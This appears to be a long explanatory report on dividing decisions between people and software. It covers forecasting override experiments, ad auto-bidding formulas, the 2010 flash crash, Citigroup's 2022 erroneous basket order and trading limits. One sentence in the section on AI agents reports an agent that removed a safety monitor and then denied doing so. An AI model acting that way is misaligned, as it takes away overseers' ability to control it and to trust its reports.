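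New car parts have no sales history for software to learn from. The retailer's buyers could ask suppliers, who see early demand because dealers buy parts from them for warranty repairs. But most of the retailer's products were older, so the buyers lost more on those than they gained on the new ones. The researchers suggested that one way to divide the work was to let buyers choose which products to stock and let software decide how to spread them over the stores.

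In a follow-up, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast that the inventory software used to make stocking decisions. This raised profits by 4.92% compared with full automation. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the step at which people intervened may not explain the whole contrast, but the results suggest that people's knowledge is more useful when they adjust a setting than when they correct the actions that follow from it.

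Kesavan and colleagues also derive a condition for when an adjustment helps. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the person's adjustment. The adjustment changes the variance of the error by

var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The first term, var(η), is always positive because any adjustment adds some noise. The covariance is negative if people tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The total falls only if the covariance is below minus half of var(η). In the experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and the covariance, which counts twice, was −2,065, so the variance fell by about 1,768. Someone with inside knowledge can still make the forecast worse by adjusting it too much.

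The merchants spread their adjustments almost evenly instead of concentrating on the products where they could help most. Among established products, they changed 79% of the forecasts in the low-margin half and 82% in the high-margin half. But the tenth of products with the highest gross margin accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain, and adjustments reduced profits in some of the low-margin groups.

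Zalando tried to separate good overrides from bad ones in advance. Its category managers follow fashion trends that are hard to turn into data, but they give each product the same discount in every country, while the software sets a price for each country. In the first of two experiments, Huelden and colleagues used a company formula to pick out the half of the managers' proposals predicted to do worst, then blocked some of these at random for 15 days. Blocking raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and increased profits by 237%. The profit increase is probably so large because profits were near zero without blocking, when part of this sample made money and part lost it.

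The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all proposals in the treatment group for 13 days. Revenue from the products with proposals fell by 38%, but profits did not change significantly. Blocking only the half that the same formula rated better reduced profits. A company can therefore let software screen the proposed overrides and keep the promising ones. However, three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, and two weeks is too short to show effects on the next season.

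Combining a person's judgement with the software's output can work better than choosing one or the other. If the person's errors average zero and are unrelated to the software's bias, the best answer is a weighted average that gives the software a weight of V / (V + b²). For the advertiser before the launch, that weight is 64% and the squared error is about 5.8, compared with 9 for the software alone. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tested a more elaborate version in a laboratory experiment and a field study. An algorithm that learned how much weight to give people's forecasts was more accurate than either letting people adjust the output or using their judgement as an ordinary input.

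People seldom find these weights by themselves. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did best in creative tasks and where people alone were better than the AI. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) highlights an experiment on fake reviews in which the AI was more accurate than people. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, and giving people the final say made the result worse.

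The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested AI far behind today's. As models improve, a person's final say probably lowers accuracy in more tasks. But even a better model can't use what a supplier told a buyer on the phone unless someone passes it on.

### Zillow's house prices

Managers can also override a setting, which affects every action derived from it. The US property website Zillow used software to price homes that it bought, repaired and resold. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business and write down $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, its chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had also raised the software's prices, through increases known as overlays, to buy more homes.

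Both explanations may be true, and we can't tell from the write-down alone how much each contributed. Even modest overlays could have mattered, because Zillow bought nearly 10,000 homes in the quarter before the announcement. If managers had added $10,000 to every offer, for example, Zillow would have paid almost $100 million more for those homes. Zillow is therefore weak evidence that people should have set the prices, because if the shareholders were right, people already set them in part, to reach a growth target.

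### How recent schemes divide decisions

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT CISR, a business research centre, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unclear the answer is from the data, and risk is how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to reverse. When both are low, software decides. When only risk is high, software can still act within limits that people set, and people handle the exceptions. When both are high, people lead and AI supports them.

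One New Zealand, a telecommunications company, lets AI agents upgrade customers' plans, provided they never get a price wrong. A person leads decisions about the network's power use because these involve trade-offs among reliability, customer experience and cost. Under both the scheme and the delegation model, high stakes alone do not require a person to decide. But the scheme doesn't account for speed, and it classes decisions as ambiguous both when information is missing and when values conflict, although these problems need different remedies. The evidence consists of 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, so it can't show whether the scheme improves results.

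*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for supply chains that makes finer distinctions within a task. A person owns the goal at every level of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent only carries out tasks. As the level rises, it also creates the tasks, breaks the goal into parts and finally interprets what the goal means. Interpretation deserves particular care, because an agent that decides what "keep enough stock" means sets much of the goal itself, even if a person formally owns it.

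Trumpler and colleagues tested their measure of autonomy in a simulation of companies that order from one another along a supply chain. Overall, autonomy was only weakly related to costs. Companies further from the final customer did better with more autonomy, while those closer to the customer did worse, so a single level of autonomy for the whole chain would have been a mistake.

Who should control a setting can also change from week to week. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who sorts situations into categories and hands over those in which the software does better on average. Suppose one week in ten is a launch week for the advertiser. The software's average squared error is 9 in ordinary weeks and 36 in launch weeks, while the advertiser's is 16 in launch weeks. The overall average is 11.7 if the software always sets the target and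 9.7 if the advertiser takes over in launch weeks. The advertiser only needs to be able to tell which weeks are launch weeks.

Greenwood and colleagues add that the best software for such a partnership may not be the best software on its own. For example, software that cannot recognise launch weeks might have to apply one correction all year, when the right correction is 0 in ordinary weeks and 10 in launch weeks. A correction of 1 minimises the average squared error, but it is slightly wrong in ordinary weeks and badly wrong in launch weeks. If a person handles the launch weeks, the software can use 0 and be exactly right in every week it still covers. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general, but in simulations, repeatedly retuning software for the cases in which people use it often worked quite well.

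The decisions people say they want to keep follow a different pattern. Wheeler and colleagues asked survey respondents how much of a task they would give to AI, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Travel averaged 2.40 and mental health 1.51. Opinions about personal finance were split: 17% of answers favoured handing over everything and 19% favoured handing over nothing. People who trusted the AI more wanted to delegate more. After accounting for trust and other factors, the researchers found no clear link between how much people wanted to delegate and a task's effect on their own long-term well-being or on other people.

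Only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request to keep review, approval or the final say, although many more described some kind of collaboration. The survey is useful for choices about values, since respondents who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation.

### Who should hold each setting on the options desk

Volatility is the hardest setting to assign, because the trader has better information but the software reacts faster. Suppose a trader's fresh estimate has a squared error of 1, which grows by 1 every hour as conditions change. A trader who revises the estimate every T hours then has an average squared error of 1 + T/2. Software that follows market prices but ignores company news might have a bias of 1.5 points, which gives a squared error of 2.25. The trader is more accurate only if they revise the estimate more often than every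 2.5 hours. A trader who makes only one estimate for the 6.5-hour day has an average squared error of 4.25.

The desk can combine the two advantages by splitting the setting. The trader decides how far volatility should be from the level implied by market prices, say two points above it, and the software adds this gap to the latest market figure throughout the day. The trader has to revise the gap after a large market move, because other traders may have acted on the news that led the trader to set it, and the software would then count that news twice.

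| Setting | Who holds it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk and largest position | A person senior to the trader | This is a choice about what the firm can bear, and a trader who earns a bonus may prefer more risk |
| Gap between the desk's volatility estimate and the market's | Trader | It depends on company news and conversations that are not in the price data |
| Current market volatility | Software | It changes too quickly for a person, and market prices provide a check |
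| Margin added to each quote | Software, within a range set by a person | The desk can test small changes, measure the profit and reverse them |
| Interest rate | Software, from a market data feed | The figure is public, so a trader has nothing to add |
| All settings for a new type of option | Trader, at first | There is little history to learn from, and the trader can ask clients and other dealers |

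Software sets the margin, even though mistakes in that setting cost the most. That cost is a reason to check the profit per trade daily instead of weekly.

In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders at investment firms cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships as reasons to expect a continuing role. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but relationships do matter if they bring in information, as they did for the car-parts buyers.

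The desk can test the division by saving the software's volatility figure whenever the trader overrides it. Once the options expire, the desk can compare both figures with the volatility that occurred. It should score the days around company announcements separately, since a trader may be more accurate than the software on those days and less accurate during the rest of the year.

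## How to write the goal: lessons from ad bidding and a market crash

Once a firm has decided who controls a setting, that person has to express it in words or numbers, which the software will follow exactly. An advertiser who wants profitable sales may ask for as many sales as possible at an average advertising cost of $50 each. These goals can lead to different bids in a million auctions, even though they sound similar.

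### From a goal to a bid

Advertisers on search engines once chose a bid for each group of keywords by hand. With automated bidding, they give software a goal and some limits, and it calculates a bid for every search. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, describes the main versions. The oldest is designed to get as many clicks as possible from a list of keywords within a daily budget. A later one is designed to get as many conversions as possible while keeping their average cost at or below a target.

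For each search, the later version works like this:

1. A model predicts p, the chance that a click will lead to a conversion. It learns this from past clicks and conversions.
2. The software turns p into a bid, using the budget B and the target cost per conversion T.
3. The highest bidder wins. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid.
4. The software records the price, and later any conversion, and adjusts its next bids.

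The second step takes some algebra. For simplicity, suppose that each auction sells one click and that the software knows the day's prices in advance. Click i costs c_i, and x_i is 1 if the software buys it and 0 if not. The software's task is to

maximise the sum of p_i x_i

while keeping the sum of c_i x_i ≤ B

and the sum of c_i x_i ≤ T × (sum of p_i x_i)

The last line says that the average cost per conversion must not exceed T. The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each limit a multiplier, which acts as a price for using the limit up. Let l be the number of extra conversions that one more dollar of budget would bring, and m the number that would come from letting total cost run one dollar over the target. A click brings p conversions. It also uses c dollars of the budget and c − pT dollars of the room under the target, so it is worth buying if

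p − l × c − m × (c − pT) ≥ 0

Solving this for c gives the most the software should pay. In a second-price auction it can simply bid that amount, because its own bid decides only whether it wins and the runner-up's bid decides what it pays. So

bid = p(1 + mT) / (l + m)

The advertiser chooses only B, T and what counts as a conversion, which determines what p predicts. A model produces the prediction, p, and the software calculates the two multipliers, l and m, from B, T and the prices it encounters.

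Nobody knows the day's prices in advance, so the software adjusts the multipliers as it goes. Aggarwal and colleagues describe one method for a bidder with only a budget. After each auction, the software compares what it paid with an equal share of the budget. If it paid more, it raises the multiplier and bids less next time. If the auctions are statistically alike, the shortfall from perfect foresight grows only with the square root of the number of auctions. Software that also has a target must coordinate the two multipliers at least a little, since adjusting them completely separately can break the limits.

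The budget is a firmer limit than the target cost per conversion. A platform can stop bidding when the money runs out, but *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true cost per conversion until the bidding is over, so those targets are generally not strict.

Some auctions charge winners their own bid instead, as Google's ad exchange has done since 2019. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) considers software that multiplies p by the same number in every such auction. If the budget is not a constraint, the best number is T, as in the earlier examples, where a 2% chance and a $40 target gave a bid of $0.80.

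### A target is an average

Suppose an advertiser can buy three groups of clicks each day.

| Group | Clicks | Chance of a sale | Price per click | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 4% | $1 | $25 |
| B | 1,000 | 4% | $2 | $50 |
| C | 1,000 | 4% | $3 | $75 |

With a target of $50 and a large budget, the software buys all three groups. It gets 120 sales for $6,000, an average of $50, because the cheap sales in group A offset the expensive ones in group C. In the formula, l is 0 and m is 0.04, so the bid is $3.00, while T × p is only $2.00. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) treats T × p as the least such software would bid in a second-price auction.

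If each sale is worth $60 to the advertiser before advertising costs, the 40 sales in group C lose $15 each. Total profit is $1,200 a day, but would be $1,800 without group C. The advertiser could switch to software that maximises value minus cost, or lower the target to $37.50, the average cost of groups A and B. So the best target may be far below what a sale is worth.

Suppose the budget is only $3,000. The software buys groups A and B and has no money left for C. The target no longer limits the bids, so m is 0 and the formula becomes p / l, which doesn't include T. Raising the target from $50 to $60 therefore changes nothing. An advertiser who tries this may conclude that raising the target is harmless, then double the budget a month later and start buying group C at a loss. It helps to check which limit is restricting the bids before judging a setting by experiment.

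Aggarwal and colleagues note that this kind of software usually reaches the limit set by either the budget or the target, unless spending more would bring no further conversions. An advertiser should therefore treat the budget as money the software will probably spend if the target allows it.

### When the software counts each sale twice

Websites usually report sales through a tag, a small piece of code that runs on the page customers see after paying. Suppose a faulty tag reports every sale twice. The target cost per sale is $50, the daily budget is $10,000, and each sale is worth $70.

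| | Dashboard | Paid orders |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Sales | 200 | 100 |
| Cost per sale | $50 | $100 |
| Daily result | $4,000 profit | $3,000 loss |

The system is exactly on target by its own measure. No single bid looks odd either, because the model learned from the same tag and now predicts twice the true chance of a sale for every click. Doubling p in the target condition has the same effect as doubling T, so the system bids as if the advertiser had entered $100, though the screen still shows $50. Someone who sees the dashboard may even raise the budget.

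The fault does less harm if only the budget restricts the bids. Each dollar then seems to bring twice as many sales, so l doubles with p and the bids stay the same. The report is wrong, but the advertiser still buys the right clicks. The bids do go wrong if the tag double-counts only some sales. If it double-counts only sales on phones, for example, the software will bid twice as much for a phone click as for an equally good click on a desktop computer, and money will move to phones even though they bring no extra sales.

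Double counting is well known enough that both large platforms document a remedy. Google tells advertisers to attach a transaction number to each sale so that its system can discard repeats. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets a firm report the same sale from the customer's browser and from the firm's server, and tells it to give both reports the same identifier. Even without these identifiers, comparing reported sales with paid orders would reveal double counting, because paid orders are recorded separately.

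A tag can also work correctly but count something the advertiser doesn't really want. If newsletter sign-ups count as conversions, the software will look for cheap sign-ups. At $5 per sign-up, with one subscriber in 50 going on to buy, each sale costs $250.

### Sales that would have happened anyway

The p in the formula is the chance that someone buys after clicking. For people who already intended to buy, this can be very different from the chance that the advertisement makes them buy.

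Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis measured the difference in experiments at the online marketplace eBay, published in 2015. eBay had been paying for ads that appeared when people searched for its name. When it stopped buying these ads on two search engines, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results, because people who typed "eBay" were already looking for the site.

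The researchers then stopped advertisements for other searches, such as product names, in about 30% of US regions for 60 days and compared sales with the remaining regions. A conventional analysis of the sales data had put the return on this advertising above 1,600%. In the experiment, it was −63%, so eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent. The advertisements attracted new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers who would have bought anyway.

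eBay is unusually famous, so the result may not carry over to smaller advertisers. In a later experiment at Edmunds.com, a US car-shopping site, Decio Coviello, Uri Gneezy and Lorenz Goette found that much of the traffic from advertisements on the company's own name did not come back through free results. But the underlying measurement problem is general. Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer compared 663 experiments at Facebook with estimates from the platform's ordinary data, which included more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes late in the buying process, such as purchases, the median increase was 5% in the experiments and 24% according to the better of their two statistical methods. If so much data can't separate people whom an advertisement persuaded from people who were going to buy, an advertiser's dashboard is unlikely to do better.

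The advertiser can correct part of this by changing the target. If the advertisements caused only one in four of the counted sales, a target of $50 means paying $200 for each extra sale, so a firm willing to pay $50 for an extra sale should set the target at $12.50. But changing the target doesn't change which clicks the software bids most for. Suppose a regular customer has a 20% chance of buying with or without the advertisement, while a stranger has a 2% chance with it and zero without it. Whatever the target, the software bids ten times as much for the regular customer. To fix this, the advertiser has to change the definition of a conversion, for instance to count only first-time buyers.

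Experiments are the best way to find the right correction, but they are often imprecise. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao examined 25 large advertising experiments and found that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A small advertiser may learn little from one test, but it can still avoid the most obvious waste, such as paying for ads on searches for its own name when no competitor is bidding on them.

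### Telling the software something untrue

In the example with three groups of clicks, the advertiser did best with a target far below what a sale was worth. Competition gives advertisers another reason to enter a number that differs from the true value. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who use learning software to play a repeated game for them. The software tries different moves and shifts towards those that would have done best so far. Each person gives their software a number, such as the value of a sale. The paper finds that people generally have an incentive to misreport this number, and that the results can be very different from what standard theory predicts.

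Kolumbus and Nisan worked this out for auctions in a 2022 companion paper. In a normal second-price auction, a bidder does best by bidding their true value. But when learning software bids for everyone, the user who reported the higher value soon wins nearly every time. The rival's software then gets nothing no matter what it bids, so it never learns to bid its user's full value. Its bids stay scattered below that value, so the winner pays less than the rival's full value, which is the price expected in theory.

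For example, suppose a click is worth $0.40 to one advertiser and $0.50 to another. If both report honestly, the first loses. If it reports $1.00 instead and the rival's losing bids average $0.30, it wins and makes $0.10 per click. In first-price auctions, each advertiser does best by reporting its true value.

The analysis covers simple learning rules and auctions without a target, so it doesn't establish which way an advertiser on a real platform should adjust T. But it does show that reporting the true number isn't always best. A firm that enters a different number should record both and the reason. Otherwise, a new employee who sees a target of $37.50 and knows that a sale is worth $60 may think the target is a mistake and change it.

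### What Google and Meta leave to the advertiser

The large platforms have been taking over most of the other choices. By 2025, Google's most automated campaign type, Performance Max, decided where advertisements ran across search, YouTube, Gmail and Maps, and combined the advertiser's text and pictures. The advertiser still set the budget, an optional target for cost or return, and the conversions to count. Google also lets advertisers mark each kind of conversion as primary, which the software bids for, or secondary, which only appears in reports. If an advertiser marks the wrong kind as primary, the software bids for the wrong outcome every time.

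Meta's automated campaigns likewise choose audiences and placements while the advertiser sets a budget and an objective. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to fully automate the creation and targeting of ads by the end of 2026. A business would supply a picture of its product and a budget, and the software would create the ad and choose who saw it. The business would still decide how much to spend and what result it wanted. An advertiser with fewer other choices to make has fewer ways to compensate for a badly chosen conversion.

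Correct settings don't protect an advertiser from faults in the platform. In April 2023, a technical problem at Meta used up some advertisers' daily budgets within hours, at far higher prices than usual. Advertisers need separate spending caps to protect against such faults.

### A sell order with no price and no deadline

A goal can also do damage because of what it leaves out. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered much of the loss within minutes. Staff at the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures markets, investigated this "flash crash" and published their findings that October. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary.

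Investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, and selling it offsets losses if share prices fall. The report did not name the seller, but the press widely identified it as the fund manager Waddell & Reed.

The group gave the job to a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". People had set the amount and the pace, and the software derived every order from those two numbers.

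High trading volume doesn't mean that buyers want to keep what they buy, because the same contract can be resold many times. Tying the program's pace to volume was therefore less careful than it sounds, though it did make the program sell less when the market was quiet. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

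If each contract the program sells leads to k trades in all as other traders pass it on, those trades bring forward the sale of another 0.09 × k contracts. When k is 5, each sale brings forward 0.45 more, those bring forward about 0.2 more, and so on, for a total of about 1.8 contracts including the first. Once k passes about 11, each sale brings forward more than one other, and the selling keeps speeding up until something stops it or the program runs out of contracts.

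At about 2:45 p.m., high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. A program set to sell 9% of trading volume would respond by selling about 2,400 more contracts, roughly twelve times what those traders had added.

The E-Mini fell by about 3% in the four minutes up to 2:45 and then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds. The exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the rest by about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly.

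The whole order took 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the same fund group had sold a similar amount using a mix of manual trading and programs that considered price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The group had therefore already used a goal that covered more factors, but it chose one that covered fewer when market conditions were much worse.

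### How much the sell order caused

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, disputed the emphasis on this order. It said the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. Waddell & Reed had already defended itself by saying that markets normally absorb trades of this size easily and that the E-Mini even rallied during its trade (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*).

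The 1.3% figure isn't very informative, because the day's volume counts a contract again each time someone resells it. It is more useful to compare only the traders who wanted to keep their new positions. According to the official report, between 2:32 and 2:45 those sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those buyers bought about 50,000 net. The program alone had sold 35,000, more than the gap of about 30,000. These figures don't prove that prices would have held without the program, since other traders might have behaved differently, but they suggest that its order was large enough to matter.

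The order still could not have done so much damage without a fragile market. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen emphasize a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps the E-Mini in line with related share funds. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large orders with the intent to cancel them, and said that this had contributed to the crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin doubted that these orders were the cause and blamed market conditions together with the way the large sell order was carried out.

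The program seems to have worked as designed. CME Group's figure of less than 9% is consistent with the pace the fund group had chosen. Better software of the same kind would have followed that pace more closely and still made the same mistake.

### How AI agents fill the gaps

The sell program had no price limit, so it sold at any price. An AI agent with the same instruction might ask about the price or choose a sensible limit itself, and developers increasingly want agents to do this. In October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

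*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews changes under which a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If the instruction is ambiguous, the model should try to produce something that works under each reading, ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. It may warn a person who seems to be making a mistake, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what that person would eventually decide as their decision. It also shouldn't get around a prohibition by passing the task to another agent.

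KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically. If a supplier's bank details have changed, the agent should ask before paying. Whoever wrote "pay the bills" probably never thought about this case, and an ordinary payment program might send the money to a fraudster. KIberblick adds that preferences the model infers from context must never outweigh explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, so a written limit is more binding than one the agent has to guess.

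OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) shows how an agent can fill gaps in an instruction before it starts. A user tells an agent to book a business trip to London on certain dates, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. The agent replies with proposed terms, some of which the user never mentioned, such as a total budget of $4,000, non-stop flights and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings. The user can correct any of them before the agent spends money. OpenAI suggested recording such terms in a fixed format, with fields for the highest cost and latest time, and required the agent to stop at a set point until someone confirms new terms.

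People have good reasons not to rely on agents to notice every gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the rulebook. She adds that a week earlier the company had described an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. The new version also lets users explicitly override the guidance on controlling side effects, which they previously couldn't change.

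When many agents act on one instruction, a wrong guess about what it leaves unstated does more damage. Suppose a finance manager tells a group of agents to cancel whichever of the company's 600 software subscriptions nobody uses. If a coordinating agent decides that "nobody uses" means no logins for 30 days, every agent will apply that rule, and one of them will cancel the tax software that the accountants open each March. If each agent picks its own rule, departments will be treated differently for no good reason. The manager can prevent both problems by asking for a list of assumptions before the first cancellation. Five assumptions take a minute to read, far less than the days it could take to check 600 cancellations.

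### A checklist for a goal

Most of the failures above come from a missing or mistaken answer to one of five questions:

- **Outcome:** What should be different in the world when the work is done?
- **Measure:** What will the software count as success, and could that number rise without the outcome improving?
- **Price:** What is the most the software may pay or give up, both on average and for the last unit?
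- **Time:** How fast may it act, and when must it finish or come back for new instructions?
- **Exceptions:** In which situations should it stop following the goal and ask?

Here are possible answers for three of the examples. The figures are illustrations, and each firm would have to choose its own.

| | Advertiser | Fund selling 75,000 contracts | Manager cancelling subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
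| Outcome | Profit from sales that would not have happened otherwise | Protection against a fall in share prices | Lower software costs without disrupting anyone's work |
| Measure | Paid orders from new customers, each counted once, minus returns | Contracts sold, and the average price compared with the price at the start | Fees saved, minus anything the company has to buy again within a year |
| Price | No sale that costs more than $60 | No sales more than 2% below the starting price | No cancellation fee above $100 |
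| Time | Spend evenly over the day, and review the target after two weeks | At most 250 contracts a minute, which takes five hours | Send the list by Wednesday and cancel on Friday |
| Exceptions | A product launch or a fault in the tracking | A halt in trading or a sudden loss of buyers | Security software and anything people use only once a year |

The answers can conflict. A fund that refuses to sell more than 2% below the starting price may end the day only partly hedged, and share prices may keep falling. When conditions conflict, the bidding formula buys fewer clicks. The May 6 program accepted any price because its instructions set no price limit. Whoever writes the goal should therefore also state which condition to relax first if the software can't meet them all. The fund, for example, should decide in advance whether an incomplete hedge is worse than a bad price.

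## How to set limits the system cannot cross

Even a well-written goal can contain a wrong number, and the software may misapply a correct one. Limits keep the damage small when either happens. A hard limit blocks an action, and the person or agent attempting it cannot override the limit. A soft limit only raises a warning, which they can dismiss.

An options desk might set a soft limit of 100 contracts, which a trader can exceed by confirming the order, and a hard limit of 500, above which the software refuses the order. A risk manager may still be able to raise the hard limit. But if the trader can edit the file that sets it, it is really a soft limit.

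### Limits on single actions and on totals

Suppose a trader means to sell $50 million of a stock but types $500 million. Software splits the order into 1,000 pieces of $500,000 each and sends them out over the day. If the only hard limit is $5 million per piece, all 1,000 pass. A $100 million limit on the original order would stop the sale before it began.

Traders call the original order the parent order and its pieces child orders. A limit on the parent order catches a typing mistake, but not a fault in the software that splits it, such as a loop that keeps selling after the first $50 million. To catch that fault, the desk needs a running total of the child orders, and the software must stop when the total reaches the size of the parent order. A limit on pace, such as orders per minute, gives people more time to notice whatever the other limits miss.

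A total limit also needs a time period and a scope. A budget of $1,000 a day allows $365,000 a year. In the earlier example, where one manager's instruction led to 600 chains of work, a cap of $100 per chain would allow $60,000 in total.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated what happened next, and each published a *Final Notice* (2024) that describes it almost minute by minute.

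The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 stocks worth about $444 billion.

The trader checked the total, but the price feed behind the field they looked at was down, so the software had filled in a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

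At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. By the PRA's count, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. One soft limit, meant for this kind of mistake, triggered a warning when a whole basket exceeded $100 million. Without price data, the software could not calculate the total, so the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see it. Instead, the trader clicked the button that overrode all the soft warnings. A second window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

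The FCA's notice traces the orders through Citigroup's systems:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the execution system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
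| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The PRA puts the erroneous orders in the execution system at $196 billion, while the FCA said when it announced its fine that controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through. The $196 billion and $189 billion figures differ because the FCA counts the seven refused orders as blocked.

The execution system was spreading the sale over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the error. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk report, expecting a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. It showed an $800 million position that would gain if shares fell, and that position was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10, about 15 minutes after entering it. One European share index had fallen just over 4% within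 five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it almost £62 million in total.

Nobody else had traced the problem to the order. The team that usually watched such orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. In the first six seconds, the execution system issued 284 alerts about very large orders, but the covering desk did not escalate them. Its staff were calling other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. According to the PRA, a separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the order had ended, and followed up four hours later.

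### The limit London didn't have

The order system's main hard limit was $2 billion per stock. The orders in the basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. A basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without breaking this limit. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million per stock three days later, but 349 orders of that size would still add up to $87 billion.

Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of a basket from May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm had never extended it to London. The FCA found that this limit alone would have cancelled the entire London basket. Citigroup added it in London 11 days after the mistake.

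A second hard limit was missing. Orders sent straight to an exchange could not exceed 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but orders sent through the slicing algorithm had only a soft limit of 30%, perhaps because they would reach the market in small pieces. The FCA concluded that the 95% limit would also have stopped every order in the basket. The execution system could suspend a stock whose price moved too far, but this control caught only eight orders. Staff had loosened its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

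The $4 billion limit works for a mistake this large but would miss many smaller ones. If the trader had typed one extra zero, the basket would have been worth $580 million, and only the $100 million soft limit would have applied to its total. The soft limit therefore still matters, and a trader is much more likely to read one line showing the total in dollars than 711 lines about individual stocks. The software should also block an order when it can't calculate the number that a limit depends on. At Citigroup, the same missing price data hid the mistake and disabled the warning about it.

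### What the trading rules require

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 six months after the 2010 flash crash. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) applies it to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these brokers to check orders before they reach the exchange. Brokers must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset total of credit or capital. They must also reject orders of the wrong price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so customers can't raise their own.

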